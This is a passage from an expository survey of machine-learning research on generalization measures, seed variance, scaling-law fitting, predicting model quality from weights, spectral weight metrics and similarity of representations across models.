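| Sharpness, with changes scaled to each weight's size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
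| The true gap plus random noise of about 2 percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

Although the spectral bound came from a well-known line of theory, it ranked networks in roughly the reverse order of their generalization gaps. Larger networks had smaller gaps, contrary to the classical expectation that more parameters mean more overfitting. Scaled sharpness performed best of the measures shown, and its Ψ score was higher than that of a noisy measurement of the true gap.

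The team assigned the learning rate, so the learning rate's effect on the gap is causal. The grid doesn't show that sharpness causes poor generalization, because sharpness is a result of training, just as the gap is, and a high learning rate could change both without either affecting the other.

Jiang and colleagues tried to address this with a second test. They held up to two settings fixed, calculated how much information a measure still gave about which network had the larger gap, and kept the lowest result over all choices of settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, scaled sharpness got 0.054, compared with 0.164 for the true gap with noise added. However, the other five settings could still affect both quantities, and fixing all seven would have left nothing to compare. They describe their approach as a small step towards causal claims.

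*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues against the averaging, because a theory should predict the effect of every change it claims to cover, and a good average can hide the failures that would refute it. The team trained thousands of networks, again on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, varying depth, width, learning rate, data set and amount of training data. Each test compared two recipes that differed in one of these, such as a depth of two against a depth of three, with ten random seeds per recipe. They scored each of 24 measures by its worst result across these comparisons.

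Every measure had at least one comparison in which it predicted the wrong direction for every pair of seeds. The breakdown by setting is more informative, since a single bad comparison among many is enough to fail this standard. Most measures did well on changes in the amount of training data, and those based on the size of the weights did best on changes in learning rate. Most measures failed most of the time on changes in depth. One of the better ones, related to scaled sharpness, did well when depth increased from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five.

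Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons of width showed a difference in generalization larger than the variation between seeds. Jiang and colleagues hadn't filtered out comparisons with smaller differences, so part of their score for width reflects how well a measure predicts noise. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, though, because most of the earlier networks used dropout, unlike most of the later ones.

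Later work has mostly supported the doubts. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) considered networks flexible enough to fit far more examples than they are trained on. They proved that no formula using only the training data and the finished network can closely estimate such a network's true error for every training method and every kind of data. The proof does not rule out a measure that works for ordinary training on natural images, and the researchers recommend looking for results about such specific combinations. It also concerns the size of the error, whereas the two large experiments concerned only which of two networks had the larger gap.

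In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) show how easily the path norm, one of the better measures in the table, can change. They trained a standard image network on growing amounts of data. With one common optimizer, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the data grew. With another, at the same learning rate, it fluctuated near 0.1. The network's error on new images barely differed between the two optimizers. A different measure was steadier but gave nearly the same values for an easy data set as for a hard one, even though the network's error clearly differed between them.

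The most encouraging recent result comes from *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the two measures together without merging them into one score. If one network is both less sharp and less complex than another, it should have the smaller generalization gap, and the paper counts how often this prediction is wrong. Guessing would be wrong half the time. For one type of network, with complexity measured by the size of the weights, the prediction was wrong in 49.5% of cases when sharpness was measured in the usual way, using only tiny changes to the weights. It was wrong in 3.4% when each weight was changed by about half its own size.

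When Cheng and colleagues pooled four architectures, the choice of complexity measure became important. The error rate was 29.9% with the size of the weights and 2.1% with the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. In one architecture without normalization layers, however, the error rate with output size was still 31.3%. The method also makes no prediction when one network is sharper and the other more complex, so its error rates look better than those of a measure that has to rank every pair. The error rates are still averages over pairs, which Dziugaite and colleagues objected to.

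### Changing only the random seed

In the simplest planned population, every model is trained the same way except for the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Any differences between the models are then due to chance.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test questions, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The team then tested them on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

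All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the small output layer's starting values and the order of the batches, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). The same paper describes later work that found two groups among the models. One group had learned something about grammar, the other mostly matched words, and the two lay in separate regions of low loss. Ordinary test accuracy barely indicates which group a model belongs to.

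A model trained with one seed can score higher than a model trained with another just because the test questions happen to suit it. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this luck from real differences between seeds by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases.

| | Spread of scores on the test set | Estimated real spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
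| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

The spreads are standard deviations, so the ratio of their squares gives the share of the variance that comes from real differences between runs. That share is about 7% for BERT-base and 86% for BERT-large. Picking the best seed of BERT-base is therefore almost useless, and the 15% of runs with the best validation scores did only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. With BERT-large, a single run can mislead badly. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.24, or about 3.2 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a recipe that is 2 points better on average would lose a comparison of one run each about a quarter of the time.

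Fine-tuning on a small data set may be unusually unstable. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) tested whether training from scratch is also unstable by extending the Pythia models to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was very similar across seeds, and larger models were consistently better on the tasks that any of the models could do. This supports inferring broad trends across model sizes from single runs.

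Individual answers were much less stable, so two models can have the same score and still get different questions right. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Models that differed only in seed had a kappa of about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5%.

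Two of the ten largest models also did clearly worse than the rest after their loss jumped suddenly during training. Statistics of their weights looked unusual long before their scores fell, but the team could predict final performance reliably only after 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Ten models are too few to estimate precisely how often this happens, and the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 56%. It is unclear whether the rate would be similar in models as large as current ones.

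Measures of gender bias varied a lot between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks are unreliable and that the models' actual biases differ less than the scores do. The two BERT studies show that a spread between seeds can come from the models or from the test. Someone with only one checkpoint can't estimate the spread.

### How far design choices move a scaling law

Developers use scaling laws to decide how large a model to train with a given amount of compute. McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) built *Gemstones* to find out how much the answer depends on which models are used to fit the law. They trained 22 language models, each with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, 3 to 80 layers and one of 11 widths. Each main run used 350 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 2 billion. Including extra runs, the collection has over 4,000 checkpoints, which are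 far from independent because they all come from the same 22 models.

The result that developers want is an exponent a in

best number of parameters = constant × computeᵃ

There are two common ways to find it. One picks out the models with the lowest loss for their compute and fits a line through them. The other fits a formula for the loss L to all the checkpoints, where p is the number of parameters and T the number of training tokens:

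L = A/pᵅ + B/Tᵝ + ε

In the formula, loss falls towards a floor ε as either quantity grows. If compute C is proportional to p × T, replacing T by C/p, up to a constant, and minimising L over p gives a = β/(α + β).

McLeish and colleagues fitted both versions to different parts of their data.

| Checkpoints used | Exponent from the best models | Exponent from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| All from the main runs | 0.458 | 0.697 |
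| Only the first 100 billion tokens | 0.499 | 0.699 |
| Only after 120 billion tokens | 0.799 | 0.752 |
| Runs with half the learning rate | 0.513 | 0.674 |
| Runs with the learning rate lowered to zero at the end | 0.597 | 0.699 |

With 100 times more compute, an exponent of 0.458 means a model about 8 times larger, trained on roughly 12 times more tokens, while an exponent of 0.799 means a model 40 times larger, trained on only 2.5 times more tokens.

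The jump to 0.799 is probably a selection effect. After 120 billion tokens, a 2-billion-parameter model has used about 40 times as much compute as a 50-million-parameter model. Dropping the early checkpoints therefore leaves only small models at low compute, which makes the best size appear to rise steeply.

The learning rate matters less than the table suggests. The runs with half the learning rate lasted only 100 billion tokens, so the fairest comparison is with the first 100 billion tokens of the main runs. That comparison changes the first exponent only from 0.499 to 0.513. Lowering the rate to zero at the end makes a bigger difference, since those runs covered at most 110 billion tokens and still gave an exponent of 0.597.

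The choice of models to analyze can matter as much as how they were trained. Chinchilla, the best-known scaling law, has an exponent of 0.513. McLeish and colleagues got 0.612 when they refitted its data using only five of the model sizes, though an earlier guide had recommended five models as enough.

The planned model shapes allow a direct test of depth. Among three models of about a billion parameters, with 8, 18 and 36 layers, the deeper ones were more accurate for roughly the same number of operations. But the wider ones trained faster on the team's hardware, so the best shape depends on whether a developer measures compute in operations or in training time. McLeish and colleagues note that the speed result may not hold for software that divides the work between processors differently.

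### Does accuracy on familiar images predict accuracy on shifted ones?

Surveys of existing models and studies of planned populations have reached different conclusions about whether an image classifier's accuracy on familiar images predicts its accuracy on images that differ from its training data, for example because they come from another source. Classifiers usually lose accuracy on such shifted images. If accuracy on familiar images predicted accuracy on shifted ones, developers could work on improving accuracy on familiar images and expect accuracy on shifted images to improve too.

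In 2020 Taori and colleagues tested 204 existing classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, on several kinds of shifted images. Under natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs of the same classes, most models fell close to a single line when their accuracy on the shifted images was plotted against their accuracy on the original test set. Training on larger and more varied data raised some models above the line. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues reported similar lines for satellite images and wildlife photographs. They also varied the architecture, the training settings and the amount of data, so their population was partly planned. They found exceptions, including tissue slides from different hospitals.

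In 2023 Teney and colleagues showed that the relation can be negative on real data, including the tissue slides. They trained classifiers with a method that pushes them to differ from one another, and kept models that others would have dropped for their lower accuracy on familiar images. They argued that earlier studies had missed these cases because their models were too similar and had been selected for accuracy on familiar images.

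A simple calculation shows how both results can be right. Suppose a classifier has a general skill q, which helps on all images, and a reliance r on a clue that works only at one hospital, such as the colour of the stain. Its accuracy is q + r on familiar images and q − r on shifted ones, apart from a constant. If q and r vary independently across models, the correlation between the two accuracies is

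(variance of q − variance of r) / (variance of q + variance of r)

If the standard deviation is 5 points for skill and 1 point for reliance on the clue, the correlation is 0.92. Swapping the two standard deviations makes it −0.92. Public classifiers range from weak to strong, and their makers train them in similar ways, so skill probably varies most. Teney and colleagues deliberately made their models differ in other ways.

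The line can therefore be a good guide to the next classifier trained in the usual way, but a developer can't use it to tell whether a particular change will help on shifted images. The planned experiment shows that trade-offs exist on real data, but it can't show how common they are among models people use, because the researchers chose the models to differ.

A recent survey shows that the relation also depends on the kind of test. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models from OpenCLIP, a public collection of models that match images with text. The models range from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and cover 16 families and 24 training data sets. Besides ImageNet, the team used two tests in which a misleading clue can affect the answer. In CelebA, the model must recognise blond hair, and gender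 is the misleading clue because few of the blond people in the pictures are men. In UrbanCars, the model must tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and a nearby object can mislead it. A model's score on each of these two tests is its accuracy on the group of images it handles worst.

| Rank correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
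| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Model size predicts ordinary accuracy well but barely predicts the UrbanCars score. ImageNet accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the CelebA score and only 0.27 with the UrbanCars score. Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0% scored 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. These scores measure accuracy on the worst group, while the earlier lines describe average accuracy on shifted images, so the results don't contradict each other.

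Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons between models in the collection that differed in size but had the same family, training data, image resolution and patch size (the size of the squares into which the model divides an image). These comparisons come closer to a planned experiment. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. On CelebA it was worse in 16, and scored 0.6 points lower on average. The correlation of 0.48 between size and score across the whole collection is therefore probably due in large part to other advantages of large models, such as better data. On UrbanCars the larger model scored 4.2 points lower on average, but it won 12 comparisons and lost 13, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

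Training data looks more promising. Models trained on a carefully filtered set of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, against 54.1% for an unfiltered set of similar size. The team attributes the whole difference to filtering, but the averages come from different models, whose architectures may also differ. In seven groups of models matched on family, resolution and patch size, larger and better-filtered data sets still tended to give higher worst-group scores.

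## Reading a model's quality from its weights

Most of the generalization measures in the last section need both the training data and the finished network. Many developers don't release that data, and testing a large model thoroughly is expensive. Some researchers therefore try to predict a model's accuracy, or the settings used to train it, from its weights alone. This is part of a wider field that treats trained weights as data for other models to learn from. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also includes searching for models and generating new weights in this field. Some detectors of tampered models work in a similar way.

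### Training a predictor

Researchers collect many trained networks and measure each one's accuracy. They reduce each network's weights to a list of numbers, train a predictor on some of the networks to estimate accuracy from those numbers, and test it on the rest.

In one of the first large demonstrations, *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 small image classifiers, 30,000 on each of four data sets. All the networks had the same architecture, with 4,970 weights, but each had a randomly chosen optimizer, learning rate, activation function and other settings. The best reached only 56% accuracy on a grayscale version of CIFAR-10, far below what larger networks can achieve.

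The team summarized each layer's weights with seven numbers: the mean, variance, minimum, maximum, median and two quartiles. They summarized each layer's biases (constants added to each neuron's input) the same way, so four layers gave 4 × 2 × 7 = 56 numbers per network. For each data set, they trained predictors on 15,000 networks and kept the others for testing.

They scored the predictors with R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a predictor explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. For the CIFAR-10 networks, a predictor made of decision trees reached 0.984 using the 56 numbers and 0.970 using all 4,970 weights. A simpler, roughly linear predictor reached 0.727 using the 56 numbers.

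An R² this high partly reflects how widely the networks' accuracies varied. Many had learned nothing and scored about 10%, the same as guessing. If the accuracies had a standard deviation of 15 points, an R² of 0.984 would mean a typical error of 15 × √0.016, or about 1.9 points. Predictions that precise can tell failed runs from good ones, but can't pick the best of several good networks.

Unterthiner and colleagues used only one random seed for each combination of settings, so that the test set would not contain near-copies of networks in the training set. They point out that an earlier study of the generalization gap used three seeds per combination and did not keep the three networks in the same split. In that study's data, the variance of the gap was about 100 times smaller among networks that differed only in seed than across the whole population, so its predictor could have done well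 just by recognising near-copies.

The predictors trained on the tiny networks could also rank much larger ResNets, a standard type of image classifier, fairly well.

### Why summaries beat raw weights

The full list of weights contains all the information in the 56 numbers, but it is harder to learn from, partly because neurons have no natural order. Swapping two neurons and their connections changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. A layer of 16 neurons has 16! (about 21 trillion) possible orders, all with the same mean and median weight.

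Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022), in *Model Zoos*, trained 50,360 image classifiers, which they divided into 27 zoos. The zoos cover eight data sets and three architectures, with between about 2,500 and 11 million weights per network. In some zoos only the seed changes. In others the training settings change too, with either the same ten seeds for every combination or new seeds each time. These are the R² values of linear predictors of accuracy for small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits:

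| Zoo | Raw weights | Layer summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Only the seed changes | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Settings change, same ten seeds | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Settings change, new seeds | −0.11 | 0.69 |

Raw weights are useless to a predictor when the seeds are new. They look useful when seeds repeat because networks with the same seed and initialization method start from identical weights, which the predictor can learn to recognise. The layer summaries don't depend on repeated seeds. With new seeds, predictors using them also identified the activation function 79% of the time and the initialization method 78% of the time, with four options for each.

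The generalization gap was much harder to predict than accuracy. In the zoo with new seeds, the layer summaries reached an R² of only 0.14 for the gap. To reach the 0.99 in the first row, the predictor probably had to learn little more than how far training had progressed, because the data include checkpoints from different stages of training and the finished networks in that zoo differ in accuracy by only about one point.

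Layer summaries have their own weakness, in that a predictor using them can fail when the weights are noisy. In *Hyper-Representations*, Schürholt (2024) trained such a predictor on MNIST networks and then altered the test networks. Shuffling the neurons left its R² at 0.99, and random noise at a relative level of 0.1 lowered it only to 0.97, but at a level of 0.3 it fell to −0.12. Schürholt proposes learning the summary with an autoencoder instead, a second network that compresses the weights into a short code and tries to rebuild them from it. The predictor then works from the code.

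### From planned zoos to public models

A large zoo can still contain only minor variations on one kind of network. Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, addressed this by varying the noise in training and the amount of data relative to the model's size. They trained about 2,500 models in 12 zoos, including 264 language models with the GPT-2 architecture, and sorted the models into five phases. In the first three phases, the model is underfitted, too small for its data, or both. In the other two, it fits its training data well and either generalizes or overfits.

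The phase labels depend on the training loss, on sharpness, and on two comparisons between networks trained with different seeds: whether a path of low loss connects their weights, and how similar their outputs are. A phase is therefore a property of a training recipe more than of a single network. With these labels, researchers can check whether a predictor works within each phase or only separates failed training from successful training.

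The team considers public repositories unsuitable for this kind of research because uploaders document their data and settings poorly. Falk, Schürholt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, tried to use such repositories anyway. They found 22,055 computer vision models on Hugging Face and kept those that loaded properly and that their software could process, until they had 2,000 for training and 200 for validation. About half had no information about their training data. Falk and colleagues acknowledge that this selection may be biased.

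They trained an autoencoder on these models and tested its codes on planned zoos of ResNet-18 networks. They compared it with an autoencoder trained on one of those zoos, whose networks had been trained on CIFAR-10.

| R² for predicting | Trained on the CIFAR-10 zoo | Trained on public models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy on Tiny ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.90 |
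| Generalization gap on CIFAR-10 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

Much of the predictive power remained, though less for CIFAR-10. However, every network in this test came from a planned zoo, so the results don't show that anyone can predict a public model's accuracy from its weights. Testing that would require accuracies for many public models on the same task, and most public models were trained for different tasks.

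Public models were more useful for generating weights. Falk and colleagues used their autoencoder to produce starting weights for 25 architectures, then trained each network briefly on ImageNet. After five epochs (passes through the training data), average accuracy was 60%, compared with 40% for networks started from random weights. This comparison favors the autoencoder, because the method builds each set of starting weights around an already trained model. An autoencoder trained on the CIFAR-10 zoo had the same advantage but reached only 31%.

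### The spectral measure

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed a measure that requires no population of networks to learn from. It uses the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix. Each eigenvalue is the square of how much the layer stretches its input along a particular direction. In a large random matrix, the eigenvalues stay within a limited range. Training introduces correlations between the weights, and some eigenvalues become much larger than the rest, which gives their distribution a long tail. Martin and Mahoney fit a power law to that tail:

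density of eigenvalues at λ ∝ λ^(−α), for λ above a cutoff λₘᵢₙ

The standard estimate of the exponent from the n eigenvalues above the cutoff is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λₘᵢₙ)

A small α means a heavy tail. If α is 2, the density falls by a factor of 4 each time λ doubles, and if α is 6 it falls by a factor of 64. According to the theory, well-trained layers have an α between 2 and 6. A higher value suggests too little training, and a lower one suggests overfitting.

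In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021) tested this measure and several related ones on public models, averaging each over a model's layers. The measures predicted the quality of image classifiers well in comparisons within a group of models. One of the most successful was AlphaHat, which multiplies α by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue.

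The restriction to groups mattered. In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021), Martin and Mahoney analysed networks from a competition to predict generalization, split AlphaHat into its two parts, and found what they describe as a Simpson's paradox. The largest eigenvalue, which reflects the scale of the weights, predicted generalization well across all the networks together but could predict it poorly among networks of the same depth. The exponent α, which reflects the shape of the distribution, worked well at each depth but could work poorly when they pooled the depths.

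α is therefore the better measure for choosing between training settings for one architecture, while the scale is better for ranking networks of different depths. Much of the scale's success in that ranking could come from depth itself, since a measure of depth alone did fairly well in the pooled comparison by Jiang and colleagues.

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, a team that includes Mahoney, tried to give such measures a firmer statistical basis. They derived one that uses only the final layer. At its best setting, it equals a constant plus

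½ × log(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues)

and lower values should mean a better model. It tracked accuracy in public image classifiers and in the Pythia and Qwen3.5 language models. However, the derivation assumes that the network fits its training data exactly, which large language models usually don't. Larger models in a language-model family also tend to be more accurate, so any quantity that changes steadily with size would track accuracy across the family.

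### The same function from different weights

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, raise a fundamental objection to measuring a model's quality from its weights. Two networks that give the same output for every input are equally good, so a measure of quality should give them the same score.

Such pairs arise easily. For example, a network might have a layer of two neurons with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The first neuron adds its two inputs, and the second neuron subtracts the second input from the first input. The network's output is the sum of the two neurons' outputs. For the inputs 5 and 2, the neurons produce 7 and 3, and the network's output is 10.

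Now multiply the first neuron's incoming weights by 3 and divide its outgoing weight by 3. The neurons produce 21 and 3, and the output is 21/3 + 3 = 10, as before. This works for every input, because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive c. But the weight matrix has changed:

| | Incoming weights | Eigenvalues of WᵀW |
|---|---|---|
| Before | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 2 and 2 |
| After | (3, 3) and (1, −1) | 18 and 2 |

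Mason-Williams and colleagues use a simpler version with one constant for the whole layer. This multiplies all the eigenvalues by the same factor, so it can make AlphaHat or the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large or small. It doesn't change α, which depends only on ratios between eigenvalues. Using a separate constant for each neuron changes those ratios, so it can change α too. If the neurons' incoming weight vectors are at right angles to each other, as in the example, the eigenvalues are the squared lengths of those vectors, and a suitable choice of constants can produce any α. Rescaling the neurons just before the final layer changes Wilson and colleagues' measure in the same way.

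The team's own case against α is experimental. They replaced the weights of a single layer in a trained network, either with the layer's weights from before training or with new random ones. Some layers turn out to matter so little that the network still works almost as well. These are averages for one type of layer in each model, with new random weights:

| Model and layer replaced | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average α of original layers | α of replaced layer |
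|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, attention input | 79.1% | 77.8% | 4.3 | 18.0 |
| GPT-2, attention input | 39.1% | 36.5% | 3.9 | 16.6 |
| GPT-2 Large, attention input | 43.9% | 43.6% | 4.0 | 22.9 |
| Pythia-1B, attention input | 47.7% | 41.6% | 4.8 | 33.6 |
| ResNet34, second convolution | 73.3% | 36.4% | 3.4 | 23.9 |

Across all the replaced layers in two image classifiers (ResNet34 and ViT) and two GPT-2 language models, α had almost no correlation with the resulting accuracy. For the language models, accuracy is the share of words or word pieces they predict correctly. A good α didn't guarantee an accurate model. In one type of ResNet34 layer, 43% of the random replacements had an α between 2 and 6, but average accuracy fell to 16%.

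These results are weaker than the rescaling argument in one respect, because the replacement only roughly preserves what the network does. Pythia lost six points and ResNet34 lost half its accuracy. One could also say that α worked as intended, since the replaced layers were untrained and most of their α values were far too high, but it did not show whether those layers mattered.

Averaging over layers makes that failure worse. The ViT has about 50 weight matrices, so replacing one attention layer raises the average α only from 4.3 to about 4.6. Replacing the output layer reduces accuracy from 79% to 0.1%, no better than guessing, but raises the average only to about 4.5, still well inside the good range.

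Defenders of weight-based measures can reply that ordinary training rarely produces such networks. Unterthiner and colleagues limited their claim from the start to weights that training actually reaches. Weight decay partly supports this reply, since it penalises the sum of the squared weights. In the small example, rescaling the first neuron raises that sum for its weights from 3 to about 18, so training with weight decay would tend to undo the change.

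Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST while holding α within a fixed range in every layer. Networks held between 18 and 20 reached 90% accuracy, about the same as networks held between 2 and 6. Ordinary networks reached 97%, so the constraint itself lowered accuracy somewhat. In another experiment, the team changed only the starting weights, and some networks that started with a high α learned well but still ended outside the usual range of 2 to 6. The team concludes that α usually falls in that range partly because developers use similar starting weights. These results are good evidence that a normal α isn't necessary for learning, but they come only from small networks on an easy task.

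The reply justifies using α as a rough check on models trained in similar ways, but not using it to certify a model from an unknown source, because anyone could rescale the weights to get a better score. Weights can also be rescaled for legitimate reasons. Some quantization methods rescale individual channels before rounding the weights, and quantized models are common in public collections.

### Do models share a weight subspace?

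A more ambitious claim is that training leads different networks to the same small part of weight space. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) reports that about 1,100 models share a low-dimensional subspace, meaning that combinations of a few directions account for most of the variation in their weights. About 500 of the models are adapters for one language model, Mistral 7B, and about 500 more are vision transformers.

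Models fine-tuned from the same base would share directions even if their fine-tuning had nothing in common. Suppose each model has the weights W₀ + Δᵢ, where W₀ is the base and Δᵢ is a change with 5% of the base's length, in a direction unrelated to the others. The direction W₀ then accounts for 1/(1 + 0.05²), or 99.75%, of the models' total squared length. To remove this effect, researchers need to subtract the base before looking for a shared subspace.

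Adapters contain only the changes to the base model's weights, but sharing a base can still make them alike. Each training step changes a layer's weights by combinations of the layer's inputs, which the frozen base model largely determines. If those inputs lie mostly along a few directions, the weight changes will too, even for unrelated tasks. Adapters trained with the same seed may also start from the same random numbers.

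A shared base could therefore explain most or all of the similarity among the Mistral adapters. Their effective sample size as evidence for a universal subspace may be close to one. The same could be true of many of the vision transformers if they derive from a few popular checkpoints.

A better test would be to train the same set of adapters on several base models that differ only in seed, such as the ten versions of each small Pythia model. Researchers would first have to match up the neurons across the base models, since their order is arbitrary. If the same directions then appeared for every base, inheritance couldn't explain them. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* also includes 3D-shape generators trained from scratch, which are more relevant to the universal claim than any number of Mistral adapters. A subspace specific to Mistral could still be useful for storing hundreds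 of adapters as short lists of coordinates.

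## Whether different models form similar internal representations

Comparing two models' weights can miss a resemblance between them, so researchers also give both models the same inputs and compare their activations. They do this to find out whether models built by different people from different data represent the world in the same way.

### Comparing activations of different widths

One model may produce 768 numbers, called activations, for each input and another 4,096, and no number in the first set corresponds to a particular number in the second. Researchers therefore compare the relationships between inputs within each model. If one model has similar activations for a cat and a dog but very different ones for a bus, they check whether the other model does too.

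The most common measure is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X hold the first model's activations, with a row for each of n inputs, and let Y hold the second model's. After subtracting the mean of each column,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ stands for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent calculation shows why the widths needn't match. Take the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, which gives an n × n table for each model whatever its width. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when one table is a positive multiple of the other.

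The main alternative is to count mutual nearest neighbours. For each input, researchers find the k other inputs with the closest activations in each model, calculate the fraction of the k neighbours that the two models share, and average this fraction over all inputs.

Here are three invented models that produce a single number for each of five items. The nearest neighbour of each item is in brackets.

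| | Cat | Dog | Wolf | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 (dog) | 2 (wolf) | 3 (dog) | 20 (bus) | 21 (car) |
| Model B | 1 (dog) | 0 (cat) | 3 (cat) | 20 (bus) | 21 (car) |
| Model C | 0 (dog) | 42 (wolf) | 43 (dog) | 45 (bus) | 46 (car) |

With k = 1, the cat, the car and the bus each have the same nearest neighbour in models A and B, so this pair scores 3/5, or 0.6. Their CKA is 0.99, because both models place the animals far from the vehicles and these large distances dominate the calculation. In models A and C, all five items have the same nearest neighbours, so this pair scores 1. Their CKA is only 0.31, because model C places the cat far from everything else and the dog close to the car.

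CKA is a global measure because every pair of inputs contributes to it. Rotating all of one model's activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change it, but stretching some directions more than others does. Counting neighbours is a local measure. It depends only on which inputs are among the k nearest, not on their order or distances.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

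*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and on different modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Under the hypothesis, images and text are like those shadows, and models recover the same reality from either.

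"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models by checking how many of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours two models shared, across 1,000 photographs. Models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks were more similar to each other than weak models were. However, 49 of the 78 models used the same small architecture, ResNet-18, and were trained with the same loss on 49 different data sets, many of them synthetic. Another 17 were vision transformers, mostly trained on large collections of real images. The strong models may therefore resemble each other partly because they share an architecture and similar data.

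The second test compared vision models with language models. The team gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to the vision models and the images' captions to the language models, then measured how much each image's neighbours overlapped with its caption's. For each pair of models, they kept the highest score from any pair of layers. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it resembled the vision models, even though most of the vision models had never been trained on text.

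The highest score was only 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or real disagreement.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. The paper argues that CKA is too strict, because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The argument is reasonable, but it means that from the start the evidence was for something weaker than a shared overall geometry.

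Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. As models are trained on more tasks, fewer representations work for all of them. Larger models are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if one exists. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, perhaps more strongly as they grow, which would further reduce the number of possible representations.

They also prove a result for an idealized world. Suppose a model learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time or come from unrelated moments. The best such model gives observations a and b activations whose dot product is, up to a constant,

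log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If each occurs 1% of the time and they occur together 0.1% of the time, this is log(0.001/0.0001), or about 2.3. If every event has exactly one image and one caption, the probabilities are the same for images as for text, so both models arrive at the same table of dot products.

Real captions leave out most of what an image shows, and a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to convey in an image. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions raised the similarity scores, as their argument predicts. They also mention another possible explanation for the similarity between models, which is that AI researchers share preferences and hardware and so build similar models.

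### Checking scores against shuffled pairs

Two models can get a high CKA score by chance. Random lists of thousands of numbers are all about equally far apart, so two unrelated models with such activations will "agree" that every input is equally different from every other. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that this inflates the scores of wide models. If someone shuffles the captions so that they no longer match the images, the expected CKA is

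√(P₁ × P₂) / (n − 1)

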